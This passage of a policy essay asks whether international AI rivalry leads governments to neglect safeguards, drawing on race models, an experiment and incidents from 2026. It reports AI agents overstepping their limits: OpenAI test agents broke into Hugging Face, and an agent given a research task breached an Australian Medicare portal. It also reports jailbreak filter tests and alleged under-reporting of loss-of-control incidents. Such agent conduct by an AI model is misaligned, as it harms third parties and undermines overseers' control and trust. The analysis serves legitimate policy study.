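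Ministers have also changed how they justify the institute. In March 2025 the UK government launched a £5 million fund for research into AI misuse and the failure of critical systems. It said the work would increase public confidence, which would lead more people to adopt AI and help the economy grow. In this account, safeguards help Britain lead in using AI and don't compete with that goal for money.

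The institute's main limitation is that it is a research body, not a regulator. It depends on companies to share their models early and to act on what it finds. This can work well while companies value its expertise, as OpenAI and Microsoft's contributions suggest they do, but it offers little protection against a developer that refuses to cooperate.

### What would settle the argument

A better estimate of spending would start with what governments actually spent in the same year, divided by purpose. Agencies that both test and promote AI would have to report their spending on each separately. Defence ministries would have to say how much of each programme's budget pays for trials of safety and reliability, even if they gave only a total and kept the weapons secret. Developers would report what they spend to comply with the law separately from what they spend on safety work they would have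 done anyway.

The results of testing matter more than the cost. Suppose a government tests 20 of the 100 powerful models released in a year, choosing them at random, and finds a serious fault in 5. About 20 of the 80 untested models probably have one too, which is a strong reason to test more. If instead testing the other 80 would find nothing, a larger budget would mostly be wasted. Neither the American nor the British testing body publishes the figures needed for this calculation across all leading models.

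The useful records on laws would show how many models a regulator inspected, how many faults it told developers to correct, how many they corrected, and what happened to those who refused. The EU can fine a company hundreds of millions of euros, but that power will deter little if the EU never uses it. American developers might be careful even without a licensing law if a few models were withdrawn.

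## Whether rivalry is the cause of the neglect

Small budgets and weak laws can show that a government neglects safeguards, but not why. If rivalry is the cause, the same government would protect people better without rivals. Nobody can test this on a real country, so researchers have built models of when competition should lower safety, and some have paid people to play a racing game. Recent decisions in Beijing, Brussels and Washington give a rough check on whether governments behave as the models predict.

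### When a country that is behind will gamble

In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team chooses its safety level once and can't wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models rivals that can wait before deploying. Two states advance at random speeds through three levels of knowledge about a dangerous military technology. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning, but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the third level can deploy safely and win, so a state benefits from waiting unless its rival gets there first.

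Victory is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1 and defeat is worth −e, where e is enmity again. A simplified example shows what this means for a laggard. Suppose it will almost certainly lose if it waits, while deploying now brings a 10% chance of disaster, a 10% chance of victory and an 80% chance that nothing changes. With an enmity of 0.9, waiting is worth −0.90. Deploying is worth (0.1 × −1) + (0.1 × 0) + (0.8 × −0.9) = −0.82, so the laggard gambles. It would wait if it were less hostile, further behind or level with its rival:

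| The state's situation | Waiting | Deploying now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, e = 0.9, 10% chance of victory | −0.90 | −0.82 | Deploy |
| Behind, e = 0.4, 10% chance of victory | −0.40 | −0.42 | Wait |
| Behind, e = 0.9, 1% chance of victory | −0.90 | −0.901 | Wait |
| Level, e = 0.9, 10% chance of victory | −0.45 | −0.46 | Wait |

In Stafford and colleagues' model, the dangerous country is hostile and behind, but close enough to have a real chance of winning. If it catches up, it has more to lose and knows how to build an equally powerful AI more safely. They therefore find that a race between equals can be safer than one with a clear leader. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite for teams that know each other's strength, but in their model teams can't wait, and the highest score always wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states deciding whether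 to pause work on superintelligence, makes a distinction similar to Stafford's, between a frontrunner that has enough of a lead to pause and a laggard that is tempted to cut corners.

This makes it hard to say whether American chip controls raise or lower the risk. The risk falls if the controls leave China so far behind that it gives up, but rises if they leave it angrier and still only months behind.

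Even a government that spends generously on safety research can increase the danger for a while. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states avoid their most powerful versions of the technology as long as each use carries a disaster risk above about 20%. If researchers reduce that risk to 16%, both states use the most powerful version at every stage, which is more dangerous than when the risk was 21% and they avoided it. Further improvements do make the race safer. The problem is also less likely to arise with more enmity, because hostile states would have used the dangerous version anyway.

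Stafford and colleagues also weaken the earlier condition that enough of the harm must fall on other countries. In a second version of their model, only the state that deploys suffers the disaster, and the main results still hold. Fear of defeat is enough to make that state neglect safeguards. As an example, they cite the American armed forces' hurried move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

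### When a small lead decides the race

Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race that also involves luck, in which the advantage a lead gives a state depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. If one state's performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is 52% when m = 1, 73% when m = 10 and 99% when m = 50.

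Suppose two states know that they are equally capable, and both choose a safety level of s. If one of them cuts its level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. The rest of the calculation follows the one for Armstrong's model. The expected benefit of the cut is e·s·mε/4, the expected loss is ε/2, and the states stop cutting when the two are equal, at s = 2/(m·e).

With maximum enmity (e = 1), both states choose complete safety when m is 2 or less, a safety level of 0.5 when m is 4, and only 0.1 when m is 20. Bitter rivals can therefore take every precaution if skipping precautions barely changes who wins.

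Much of today's competition in AI doesn't look decisive, because customers can switch to another model and a developer three months behind still has a business. The race would become decisive if AI began to design much better successors and a short lead grew quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can itself add to the risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find support in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States was spending heavily and keeping its work secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to a more decisive race. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so greater enmity could explain the change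 equally well.

States that learn how strong a rival is may discover that they are far apart and ease off, or that they are close and cut safety steeply. In the main numerical example, where enmity is high, public knowledge makes the race more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6.

Ignorance of a rival's progress can speed up a race, as it did with missiles in the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. But accurate information can speed up a race too. After the world saw the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit, President Eisenhower revived an American satellite programme that he had treated as a low priority.

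Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. They do suggest that publishing a reliable estimate of the gap between American and Chinese AI could ease or intensify the race, depending on the size of the gap.

### How the most reckless rival sets the standard

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) considers rivals who decide how much freedom to give their AI. More freedom makes the AI more powerful, but beyond some unknown point it causes a catastrophe for everyone.

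Suppose one country sets the level of freedom at 60 and another sets it at 40. The risk of catastrophe depends on the higher level, so the second country's caution does not reduce the risk unless the first is cautious too. The second country can move to 60 without adding to the risk, and it competes better if it does. Once the two are level, the country that values victory most decides whether to go higher, and the other follows.

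The risk of catastrophe can be high even when every player fears disaster far more than it wants to win. In Polborn's numerical example, the keenest player values victory at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. With two players, the probability of catastrophe is 6.7% in a moderately decisive contest and 41.7% in one ten times as decisive.

National laws have not converged on the loosest, as they would if they followed this pattern. The EU and China both impose duties that American federal law doesn't. However, the model concerns what AI systems can do, not how they are regulated. Chinese rules on political content may do little to limit how powerful an AI system becomes, and European rules apply to American companies without obliging the US government to adopt them. Laws can therefore differ while the most capable systems become equally risky.

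Polborn also finds that the danger is greatest with two rivals. With five, the probabilities fall to 4.5% and 32%, because a player that loosens its controls slightly is less likely to beat four others than to beat one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for companies. In its model, an industry has a fixed pool of resources, which companies divide between speed and safety, and splitting the industry among more companies moves resources towards speed. It is therefore unclear whether a world with many AI powers would be safer than a contest between the United States and China.

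### What carries over from companies to states

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of companies, each one races even though it expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. This reasoning applies at least as well to governments, because no country can opt out of a worldwide disaster. The critical number is less helpful for governments, since only two have companies at or near the frontier.

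The same model explains why a company might ask for regulation out of self-interest, because if its competitors must follow the same rules, it doesn't have to choose between safety and keeping up with them. Governments have no higher authority they could ask for such rules.

In other models, competition can make rivals more careful. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies may release AI too early to gain an advantage, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost. A health ministry could likewise wait to see how well AI works in another country's hospitals.

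In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh find that two companies race when the technology's danger is low and both hold back when it is high, because a disaster would end both companies' profits. In between, either outcome is possible. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, the two governments may be racing mainly because they don't believe in the danger, and better evidence of it could slow them down without a treaty. A RAND model, in which states weigh the advantage of moving first against the risks, suggests instead that their incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

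Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives the most detailed figures in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, three companies in one country divide their compute among customers, safety research and research to make AI more capable. They race through a "takeoff" period, which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months when the companies race, with a 75% probability of catastrophe, and 69 months under a common rule on how much research each may do, with a 6% probability.

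Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on making AI more capable, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose this split. The 69 months and the 6% follow from these and other inputs. If the probability of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

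If the risk is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, although those researchers were not asked to assume a rapid takeoff.

Gan also separates two reasons why racing is riskier than a common rule. Companies want the prize for arriving early, and each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. On average, the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case. So even in a model built around a race, the wish to win may explain less than half of the extra risk.

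The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't slow the race in this model, because it sets no limit on speed and each company gains as much as before from arriving early. But if audits under the accord led every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would also do more research on capabilities. Gan doesn't estimate whether the audits would have that effect.

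All three companies are in the same country, so one government could impose the common rule by law. Foreign rivalry explains a failure to do so only if fear of another country stops the government from acting.

### An experiment with paid players

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and the player who had gone furthest won a prize.

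Each unsafe choice increased a player's own risk of a setback, which could wipe out the earnings of anyone who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose unsafe development in six rounds out of nine would face a risk of 60% × 6/9 = 40%.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that group played more or less safely than the others.

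They then looked for patterns they had not predicted in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was imitation. Among players who had just played safe and whose position in the race was average, the odds of choosing unsafe development were 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had just chosen it. This link was weaker in another analysis and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

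The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two similar analyses. The pattern didn't hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice.

The experiment also has no group that played without a rival, so it can suggest how people behave within a race, but not whether racing makes them act less safely.

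Paid participants are a poor substitute for governments. They risked a small sum of their own, while a government's mistake can kill people who had no part in the decision. Ministers have months to decide and officials to advise them, and they may lose office if things go wrong. Nearly half the participants lived in or came from South Africa. The result can also depend on who plays. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with language models and found that they followed more extreme policies than people did. Of the game's results, the imitation most plausibly applies to governments, because they also watch and respond to their rivals.

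### Reasons that don't depend on a rival

In the basic models of Armstrong, Stafford, Emery-Xu and Polborn, a country without rivals has no reason to reduce safety, because the only benefit of taking a risk is a better chance of beating a rival. A real country with no rivals would still want higher growth and cheaper hospitals, and might skip tests to get them sooner. The models show how rivalry could cause neglect, but not how much of it rivalry causes, because they leave out every other cause.

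Governments may also neglect safeguards because they hope AI will bring economic growth. Rachel Reeves wants AI to raise British productivity, and Britain would want that even if no other country used AI. But a desire for growth leads ministers to neglect safeguards only if they think safeguards slow adoption, and the British government has argued that research into AI misuse will make the public more willing to use AI.

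Ideology explains some changes that rivalry can't. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI as soon as he took office, though the United States had been competing with China just as much before then. Sacks could prefer liability to government approval in any industry, with or without a foreign rival. But both administrations restricted chip exports and neither secured a general law on frontier AI, so the change of party doesn't explain everything.

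Lobbying is harder to separate from rivalry, because companies use China as an argument against rules. One way to tell them apart is to look at rules that could hardly affect the race, such as Utah's disclosure rule for mental health chatbots, which doesn't delay frontier models. If politicians who cite China also try to remove rules like this one, their real reason is probably a dislike of regulation or the influence of the companies.

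Governments may also hesitate because scientists disagree about how dangerous AI is. This could justify waiting before passing a detailed law, but is a poor reason to keep the research budget small. A government that didn't know whether a bridge was safe would pay an engineer to inspect it. Uncertainty therefore explains the lack of an American licensing law better than it explains a budget of only $11.0 million for a testing centre.

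Finally, some safeguards fail because legislatures are slow. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed when a session of Parliament ended, and international competition isn't needed to explain that. But slow procedure can't explain decisions that a government makes quickly and on purpose, such as the creation of a board that can waive the Pentagon's requirements within weeks.

### Beijing, Brussels and Washington

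China is a difficult case for the simplest version of the rivalry argument, which is that a government trying hard to catch up will put off safeguards. China was behind the United States in 2023, when it began to require security assessments for some AI services.

The most likely explanation is that the Communist Party wanted control over what chatbots tell people and thought it worth some delay. Rivalry didn't stop the government from regulating a harm it cared about. By contrast, China's guidance on losing control of AI carries no penalties. That could be because binding rules would slow Chinese developers, or because the party worries less about this danger.

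Stafford and colleagues' model doesn't settle the question. In the model, a laggard may gamble or wait, depending on its hostility and its chances, so either caution or recklessness by China would be consistent with the theory. To test the model, someone would have to measure hostility and capability before predicting what China would do.

The European Union postponed its rules on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, partly to help European businesses compete, which is a form of rivalry. But it left its rules on frontier models in force, and it would have relaxed those first if fear of losing a race to AGI had driven the decision.

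A less flattering explanation for the difference is that most companies that build frontier models are American or Chinese, so strict rules for them cost European firms relatively little, while rules on hiring software apply to employers in every member state. The late technical standards could also have caused the delay without any pressure from abroad. Slow administration and the hope of growth explain the EU's decision better than a race for the most capable AI does.

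The US government's actions in June 2026 seem to contradict the rivalry argument. The government took two of Anthropic's models off the market during a race that it says it must win. The president's quarrel with the company might explain this, but it doesn't explain why the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release.

Rivalry may have encouraged both decisions. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and a government that fears China has a reason to stop Chinese spies from stealing a model and Chinese hackers from using it. The same fear gives it a reason to reject a long test for faults that would mainly harm Americans. Rivalry can therefore lead a government to strengthen security against outsiders while weakening protection against its own country's AI.

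The American armed forces provide the clearest evidence that rivalry lowers safety. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 openly ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. Officials wrote it to instruct their own commanders, so it is better evidence of their beliefs than a company's appeal to Congress would be. The ranking also fits the models, since enmity is high in war and a small lead in speed could decide a battle.

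Trump's stated reason for postponing his executive order in May 2026 also suggests that rivalry causes the neglect, but it is weaker evidence than the Pentagon's instructions because Sacks reportedly opposed the order.

These cases suggest that rivalry is an important cause of neglect in military AI and a contributing cause in American policy on frontier models. It explains much less of the neglect of everyday harms such as unfair hiring, where governments face little danger of losing a decisive race and have other reasons for delay.

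### Evidence that could separate the causes

Researchers could compare how governments treat rules that would delay frontier models and rules that would not after a rival makes a sudden advance. Suppose American lawmakers adopt 10 of 20 proposed rules of each kind in the year before a powerful Chinese model appears. If they adopt 3 of the first kind and 10 of the second in the following year, rivalry is a good explanation. If they adopt 3 of each, they have probably turned against regulation in general. Researchers would need several such events, because an election or a recession could produce the same pattern once.

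Records of private discussions would help to show whether officials neglected safeguards because of the race or only used it as an excuse. If they discussed how many weeks a test would take and what China could do in that time, they took the race seriously. If they talked mainly about donors, or had decided before anyone mentioned China, the race was an excuse.

The strongest test of whether rivalry causes the neglect would be to see what a government does when its rival accepts limits. If China accepted limits that American inspectors could check, and Washington then adopted similar ones, fear of China would have been holding Washington back. If Washington still refused, the obstacle would be domestic. Fernández Domingos and Han could run a small version of this test by adding a group with no opponent and another whose opponents had to play safe.

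## Whether weak safeguards lead to more and worse harm

Neglecting safeguards does damage only if they would have made harm rarer or less severe, whatever the reason for the neglect. Each effect needs separate evidence. For example, Britain's ban on tools for making sexual images of children should make such images rarer, while the American law on removing intimate images limits the damage once someone has made one.

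### How safeguards reduce harm

Testing before release makes harm rarer if testers can find the fault and someone can block the release of a model that fails. It does not prevent harm that a model causes while still inside the developer's laboratory.

Security protects systems from harmful AI. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, told a Senate subcommittee about an attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attempt failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). That precaution worked no matter who had built the AI. Gaudette also said that many small and medium-sized American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

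Mandatory reporting usually comes too late to prevent the reported event, but it lets victims know to check their records and alerts other companies to a weakness they may share. Investigations also help to prevent repeats. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that the government must examine systemic failures to inform regulation. An inquiry into one company's faulty test could miss the same fault in its competitors' tests.

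Helping victims reduces their losses. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000. Someone who pays a caller with a cloned voice should now get most or all of the money back. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to block suspicious payments, so the rule may also make fraud rarer. Recovery plans also limit damage, as when a hospital can work from paper for a day after its software fails.

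An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose AI agents cause 200 incidents a year in one country, and each does £1 million of damage on average. A testing rule would prevent 30% of the incidents. An emergency service that quickly isolates faulty systems would reduce the average damage by 40%.

| | Incidents | Average damage | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 200 | £1.0 million | £200 million |
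| Testing rule | 140 | £1.0 million | £140 million |
| Emergency service | 200 | £0.6 million | £120 million |
| Both | 140 | £0.6 million | £84 million |

The emergency service does more good than the testing rule, but the number of incidents stays at 200, so anyone who looked only at the count would think the service had failed.

The average damage per incident can also mislead. Suppose 199 of the 200 incidents cost £100,000 each and the other costs £180.1 million. A test that prevents 100 of the small ones halves the count, but total damage falls only from £200 million to £190 million. Average damage rises from £1 million to £1.9 million, although nobody is worse off. If most harm comes from a few very bad events, a government should care more about preventing or containing those events than about the total number of incidents.

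### What incident records count

Recorded AI incidents are rising. Stanford HAI counted 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, whose editors review cases that the public submits. The OECD's monitor uses software to search the news for AI incidents and for hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. It typically finds several hundred a month, roughly as many as the database lists in a year. The totals differ so much because the two sources collect and define incidents differently.

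In its report on internet crime in 2025, the FBI counted complaints involving AI separately for the first time. There were more than 22,000, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4% of all reported losses. The true figure is probably higher, because a victim who never realises that a voice was fake won't mention AI. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes sexual images of children, identified 13 AI-made videos of child abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

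The rise in abuse videos is too large to dismiss, and the charity's analysts check the material themselves. But video generators became much better and easier to use in 2025, while British law on such images did not become weaker, so harm grew because the technology improved faster than the safeguards. A government can be at fault for failing to update safeguards, but this is different from removing them.

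More use also produces more incidents. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from about 400 million in February 2025 to 800 million in October. The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, so incidents may have grown more slowly than use. If so, each use became safer on average, even though more people were harmed.

Better reporting can make a successful policy look like a failure. Suppose public records in the invented country include 20% of the 200 incidents, or 40. The government then introduces the testing rule, which cuts the true number to 140, and a reporting law, which raises the recorded share to 60%, or 84 incidents. The recorded number has more than doubled, even though the true number has fallen by 30%.

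Real records have large gaps of this kind. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Senator Andy Kim warned at the September hearing that companies may never report many incidents.

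Changes in what people count can matter even more. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects US reports of child abuse material, received about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and more than 1 million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had searched data it was collecting to train AI. Much of the increase therefore came from a company checking for abuse images before it trained a model, which is itself a safeguard. The increase is weak evidence of how many images people made with AI.

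### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a test of its models' hacking abilities. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Xinhua reported that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days and that the agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

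Hugging Face's own security limited the damage after safeguards at the source of the attack had failed. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. According to a letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), it had disrupted the attack and begun investigating before OpenAI made contact.

The damage was modest, but the next case may not be as mild. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told the senators that companies that automate AI research will have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). By his argument, accidents could become more severe without becoming more frequent, because each could involve far more agents, working faster than people could follow.

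The US government's main response was an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. According to Basu, it made industry self-regulation the official answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. California went further and sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

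The suit could change OpenAI's behaviour, but the fines alone might not. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both, the total would be $400,000, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size, though a court could count many more violations. The state also wants the court to order the defendants to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost OpenAI much more.

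The most obvious missing safeguard was a rule on how developers must isolate and monitor agents during internal tests. OpenAI found that the guardrails it uses in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. A company can't block all hacking in a hacking test, but it can watch for agents that leave the test, which the federal government had not required. The executive order that Trump postponed in May 2026 was about reviewing new models, so even a stronger version might not have covered an internal test.

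The government was also partly responsible for reporting. California's incident-reporting law was in force, but its loss-of-control provision covers only cases that cause death or bodily injury. A narrow definition spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but it can also exclude near misses that would warn others.

Rivalry between governments explains some of the reluctance to act. At the hearing, Senator Gary Peters feared that slowing development would put the United States at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits, and Senator Joni Ernst said that China wouldn't pause. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents operate freely. But Peters and Ernst spoke after the break-in, so their remarks are better evidence of why Congress might hesitate now than of why it had no rule in July. Requiring a company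 to monitor its own tests is also a much smaller demand than a pause.

Competition between companies explains what happened inside OpenAI more directly than competition between governments does. Kokotajlo described OpenAI and Anthropic as racing each other towards superintelligence. The US government could have required both companies to take the same precautions without waiting for China.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

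On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, deleted data or kept its access to the portal.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

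1. OpenAI's security staff had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past agent runs.
2. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, another 29 days later. It used an address for tip-offs from the public.
3. Staff at the agency first saw the email the next day. The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it.

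OpenAI accounts for about 83 of these 92 days and the Australian government for nine. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected mainly to OpenAI's delay. He also raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed with the late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the incident might have affected three other government systems.

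The 83-day delay probably did little further damage if OpenAI's review was right. But a company's own review is weaker evidence than an independent one, particularly when investigators start months late. The delay would have mattered a great deal if the agent had kept its access or taken medical records.

Australia could have secured the portal better, which might have prevented the breach. It could also have made sure that a warning reached senior officials within hours. Jha (2026), in *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, asks who is responsible for keeping government systems secure, which matters because a human hacker might have found the same weakness.

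Australia alone would have found it harder to legally require OpenAI to notify the victim promptly, because the developer and the agent were abroad. The United States could have imposed this duty more easily, but the harm fell on another country's government. People who blame rivalry worry about this externality, but it would exist even if the United States had no rival.

Rivalry explains little of what Australia failed to do. Australia isn't a serious contender to build frontier AI, and its portal and tip-off inbox have nothing to do with China. The government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, but in its national AI plan of December 2025 it chose to rely on existing law while it pursued the technology's economic benefits. Hope of growth explains that choice better than fear of a rival does. After the breach, the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and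 it now has more reason to introduce the AI safety law it plans for 2027.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths. Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault. The Washington Post (2026) reported that an intelligence error on the target list probably led to the strike.

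People dispute what part AI played. Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays this report, but its headline overstates the findings by mentioning only AI. Erfan writes a newsletter openly hostile to the administration.

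Bloomberg also reported that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the site. EconoTimes reported that the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. Both could be true, and a person who approves a machine's recommendation without checking it adds little protection. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026.

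CNN's sources said the platform on which the Pentagon develops targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In Bloomberg's account, by contrast, people trusted software too much. A different AI system would not have prevented the mistake CNN's sources described unless officials had also been required to stop when it warned them.

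The safeguard missing here was entirely the US government's responsibility. The Pentagon had assigned about 200 people to preventing and investigating civilian harm, but former staff told ProPublica that around 90% of this work had stopped. At Central Command, which ran the campaign in Iran, the team shrank from ten people to one before officials refilled a few posts. The team's work included updating the list of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not attack. Maps had marked the building in Minab as a school since at least 2013.

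Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reported that more than 45 senators complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about cuts to an office required by Congress. ProPublica reported that another group of lawmakers said the cuts might have broken federal law.

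A full team might not have saved the school. An official told CNN, in the report that Egypt Independent carried, that the failures went back years, so the mistaken record seems to have survived while the civilian-protection programme was growing. The former staff also have an interest in defending their work. Still, checking old entries was their job, and the cuts left far fewer people to do it.

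Rivalry in AI explains these cuts poorly. They began early in 2025, when Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. Critics of the programme had also argued that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. Neither reason depends on China's progress in AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy, which accepted imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, appeared seven weeks before the strike, but no public evidence connects it to the decision to attack. The war and a general preference for speed are better explanations.

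### Comparing harm with and without a safeguard

The three cases suggest which safeguards might have helped, but each happened only once. Finding out whether a safeguard reduces harm in general requires a comparison.

Tests of misuse filters come closest to an experiment, because researchers can give the same model the same requests with the filter on and off. In early 2025, Anthropic tested a filter on 10,000 machine-written attempts to trick a Claude model into giving dangerous information. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the filter and 4.4% with it, so it stopped about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

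This shows that the filter changed the model's answers, but not how many people it protected. Suppose 100 criminals would have got help from the unfiltered model, and the filter stops 95. If 35 of those 95 then find a model without a filter, 40 criminals still get help, a reduction of 60%. Some will find one, since DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with nearly all malicious requests in the American government's test. A national rule can make all domestic developers use filters, but can't easily stop people from downloading a foreign model.

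OpenAI's finding about its public guardrails is a similar comparison of safety systems. According to Information Age, the agent in the Medicare case also lacked the usual safeguards of public models. But internal agents do different work from public ones, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had asked them to hack, so internal agents' worse behaviour could come partly from their tasks. Detecting an attack is also only useful if someone stops it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments.

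Comparing periods is harder, because so much else changes. ProPublica reports that monitors recorded 21 American strikes in Somalia in 2024, with 189 deaths, and at least 125 strikes in the first year of Trump's second term, with up to 359 deaths. Strikes rose about sixfold, but deaths per strike fell from 9 to fewer than 3. Critics of the cuts to civilian protection could cite the rise in strikes, and defenders could cite the fall in deaths per strike, but neither figure shows whether the cuts led to more civilian harm, because the totals include fighters and the targets may have changed. The figures also don't show whether AI played any part.

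Mistaken strikes also happened before the cuts. An American gunship hit a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, and an American missile killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives in Kabul in 2021. The civilian-protection programme was a response to such strikes, so it began after a bad period. Fewer deaths in the following years could be partly due to the end of the war in Afghanistan.

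Comparisons between places can understate a rule's effect, because the rule may also protect people outside its territory. A researcher who found equal harm in California and Texas might conclude that a California law had failed when it had reduced harm in both states.

The Take It Down Act is a more promising case. Since May 2026, it has required American platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Researchers could compare how long such images stayed online before and after that date. This would measure the severity of the harm rather than its frequency, since the removal duty mainly limits how far an image spreads after publication.

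### What experts expect
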